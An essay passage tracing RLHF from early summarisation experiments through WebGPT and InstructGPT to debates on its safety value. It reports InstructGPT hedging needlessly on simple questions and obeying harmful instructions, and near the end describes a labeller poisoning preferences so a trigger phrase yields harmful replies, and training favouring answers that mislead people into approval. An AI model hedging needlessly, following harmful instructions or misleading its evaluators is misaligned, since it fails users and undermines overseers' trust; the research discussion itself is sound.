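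Programming problems don't need a model as judge, because tests show whether a program works. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on competition problems. For each test problem, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. It solved 15.2% of the problems after imitation alone and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Training on fresh outputs with iterative DPO raised this only to 3.2%. PPO's reward came directly from the tests, so these results concern the optimiser rather than learning from human preferences.

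PPO's settings also mattered far more for code than for conversation. Xu and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch, used larger batches and gradually updated the reference model towards the policy. On Anthropic's dialogues, the three changes together raised PPO's score on an independent reward model from 0.706 to only 0.718, while DPO scored 0.611. On introductory programming problems, the model solved 38.6% within five attempts before reinforcement learning. PPO without the changes cut this to 18.0%, and PPO with them raised it to 44.4%.

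## How much of large-model alignment came from these experiments?

Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues trained a separate model for each task, such as continuing fiction cheerfully or summarising Reddit posts. In 2022, OpenAI used much the same procedure to train a single model, InstructGPT, to do the various tasks its customers asked for. ChatGPT followed later that year, so comparing InstructGPT with the earlier experiments is a good way to judge how much they contributed to chat assistants.

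### From summaries to web searches

OpenAI had already tried the method on a harder task. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Each answer came with quotations from web pages, so people could check its claims without doing their own research.

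The reward model and the reinforcement learning, with its KL penalty, followed the 2020 summarisation project. But best-of-N sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with PPO. Part of the difference may come from having 64 chances to find a useful page. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

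### One model for every request

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from customers who used OpenAI's website to try an earlier version trained only by imitation. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, while only 4% asked for a summary.

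OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the training data.

| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | Labellers' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write a good answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank four to nine outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. However, many pairs from the same prompt share an output. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model was trained on each output up to eight times in a single pass and began to memorise the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for one prompt together and averaging their losses.

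The policy then trained with PPO to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + γ · log π(z)

The first two terms are the reward and KL penalty from the earlier experiments, with the imitation-trained model as the reference ρ. The third term is new and rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8.

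Imitation and PPO together took less than 2% of the computing needed to pretrain GPT-3.

### What labellers liked about InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

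That last result is as famous as the small summariser's win in 2020, and it has a similar weakness, because GPT-3 had learned to continue web text and often didn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

A stronger baseline was a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the labellers' answers. InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. Unlike in 2020, both models had learned from answers written by the same labellers. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because InstructGPT was also trained on the labellers' rankings. The imitation model might have done better if the labellers had spent their ranking time writing more answers.

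In the 2019 experiments on style, the people who supplied the training data also judged the results. OpenAI avoided this problem with InstructGPT by having a second group of contractors, who had produced none of its training data, compare it with GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced the data.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results for general knowledge are less clear. The InstructGPT paper reports in its introduction that the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but in its results section, which uses human ratings, it describes the improvement as small but significant. The difference probably comes from the test's automatic scoring.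 According to the acknowledgements, two of the test's creators pointed out that this scoring exaggerated the gains.

InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was no better without that instruction. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

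The labelling instructions may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from telling labellers to reward humility. As with the copied summaries of 2019, labellers seem to have rewarded something that was often a sign of good output, and the model learned to do it too much.

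### The price on other tasks

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some standard tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO | PPO with the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
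| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible next event (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the performance lost during PPO on reading comprehension and translation. It did little for DROP, where most of the loss had already happened during imitation. Preference training therefore caused only part of what OpenAI called an alignment tax.

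On the smallest model, the researchers strengthened the KL penalty by raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. Some of these losses remained, even though the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly protect skills that those prompts seldom use.

### Parts and people

Ouyang and colleagues write that their method follows the work of Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams. They also mention the dialogue work of Jaques, Yi and Hancock and the translation work of Kreutzer as influences on the summarisation research. The table traces the main parts.

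| Part of the method | Earlier experiment | In InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from comparisons | Christiano and colleagues, games and robots | Inherited |
| KL penalty in training a language model on comparisons | Ziegler and colleagues, style and summaries | Inherited |
| Imitation, then a reward model, then PPO | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Inherited |
| Value function that starts from the reward model | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Inherited |
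| Training labellers and staying in close contact | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Inherited, with a new screening test on sensitive content |
| Examples to imitate | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries by Reddit users | Changed to answers by hired labellers, as in Wu and colleagues' book project |
| Comparing two outputs | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Changed to ranking four to nine |
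| Inputs for a single task | Ziegler and colleagues, book excerpts | Changed to customers' requests of many kinds |
| Mixing another loss into reinforcement learning | Paulus and colleagues, imitation loss for news summaries | New form, using pretraining text |
| Having people attack the model | Dinan and colleagues, offensive messages | Not used, but suggested for later |

Most of the core procedure came from the summarisation work, and the style experiments contributed an earlier version of it. The research on safer chatbots contributed very little. It has more in common with the work on Anthropic's and DeepMind's assistants, whose developers also asked people to provoke harmful replies.

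The author lists show the same continuity. Stiennon was second author of the 2019 paper and first author of the 2020 paper. Ouyang was second author in 2020 and first in 2022. Eight of InstructGPT's 20 authors had worked on at least one of five earlier projects: the 2017 work on games and robots, the 2019 and 2020 language experiments, the book summaries and WebGPT. Paul Christiano had worked on all of these except WebGPT. Amanda Askell, another InstructGPT author, had moved to Anthropic by the time InstructGPT appeared and led Anthropic's 2021 paper on assistants.

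The influence of these experiments on large-model alignment is well documented. It is harder to establish whether assistants needed them, because other researchers were getting models to follow instructions without asking anyone to compare outputs.

### Instructions without preferences

Instruction tuning usually means fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each phrased as a written request. Two well-known examples, FLAN and T0, used existing datasets for tasks such as translation, classification and question answering. The model simply learns to imitate the answers in those datasets.

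Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public datasets, FLAN and T0. Both versions were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. But labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. Much of this gap probably came from the mix of tasks in the training data rather than from training on preferences. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, which the public datasets mostly lacked. The model trained only on labellers' answers also beat both versions.

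News summaries seem to offer a stronger case for instruction tuning. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, with a leading summariser trained on news datasets and with the original T0. It used 200 CNN and BBC articles too recent to have been in the test sets. Readers overwhelmingly preferred text-davinci-002, although its summaries scored on average about seven ROUGE-L points lower than the earlier summarisers'.

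Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, then tried to find out why such models did well. Crowdworkers judged whether summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles were faithful to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated the summaries' coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
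| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| The same model, given five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million parameters | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion parameters | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Dataset's reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mattered more than size. The second row suggests why. Given five examples, plain GPT-3 came close to the largest tuned model, even though people rated the dataset's own summaries poorly. GPT-3 could evidently summarise an article already, and much of what it lacked was a clear indication of what the user wanted.

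However, neither study rules out a role for human preferences. Zhang and colleagues count both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as instruction tuning, and they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Goyal and colleagues didn't know the details either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, says text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, it learned from people's judgements without PPO. The studies do show that a model can summarize news well without preference training specific to that task, which fits InstructGPT's success on many tasks at once.

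*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares 19 newer small models and finds that most summarise news about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions were often more consistent with the facts. The Llama 3.2 family did benefit from tuning, because its untuned models included too many details.

For a familiar task like this, training on preferences may add little once the model understands the request. It matters more where many answers would be acceptable but some are clearly better, as with most of what OpenAI's customers wanted. The best measurement of its value there is still from InstructGPT, whose answers labellers preferred 73% of the time to those of a model trained only by imitation. That figure doesn't show how much better the answers were, since labellers could consistently prefer a small improvement.

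### Did the research make AI safer?

Christiano defended the research in the 2023 post that drew the comment about text-davinci-002, arguing that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Many proposals for supervising more capable AI also depend on learning from slow, expensive human judgements, and RLHF showed that this was practical. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people will struggle to evaluate what very capable systems do.

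Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano thinks this effect was small because imitation works nearly as well. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimating that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy access had mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The commenter doubted that anyone could easily have written suitable dialogues, especially ones that would stop a chatbot from making controversial remarks.

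Christiano and the commenter agreed more on the numbers than on the causes. The commenter estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in several ways, so these guesses can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

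If imitation works nearly as well, the early experiments did little to speed up AI or to improve how assistants behave. Christiano's case therefore depends mainly on what researchers learned and could build on. That is a reasonable defence of the 2019 and 2020 projects, which tested whether the method worked, but a weaker argument for relying on RLHF to keep a product safe.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concentrate on that second use. They separate problems that better RLHF could reasonably address from "fundamental" ones, which would require a different method. They put careless labellers, biased selection of labellers and deliberate corruption of the data in the first group. For example, a malicious labeller could prefer harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase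 later triggers harmful replies from the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible this would be.

Two of the fundamental limits that Casper and colleagues describe follow directly from the experiments on summaries. First, people can't reliably judge difficult work, even with unlimited time. For example, labellers working alone missed most of the deliberate flaws in summaries. Second, because the reward measures approval, training favours answers that mislead people into approving of them. Casper and colleagues add that limited budgets force a choice between cheap and careful feedback, which makes long conversations especially hard to cover.

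Like Christiano, Casper and colleagues accept that human approval fails as a guide when people can't tell good work from bad. They conclude that developers need several independent safeguards, while Christiano wants research on helping people judge. The two positions differ mostly in emphasis, and neither InstructGPT's success nor its faults can show how soon these limits of human judgment will become dangerous.

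### Human preferences in 2026

Preference training is now only one of the stages in Lambert's textbook. In programming or mathematics, a test can often replace the labeller. For safety, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards replaced much of the human judging with models that apply written principles or rules.

People still write the principles and rules, and their reactions can still enter the reward directly, as users' votes did in the 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is hard to say how much these judgements now contribute. The refusal rates in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for example, reflect all of a model's training, so they can't show how much of its behaviour came from human comparisons.
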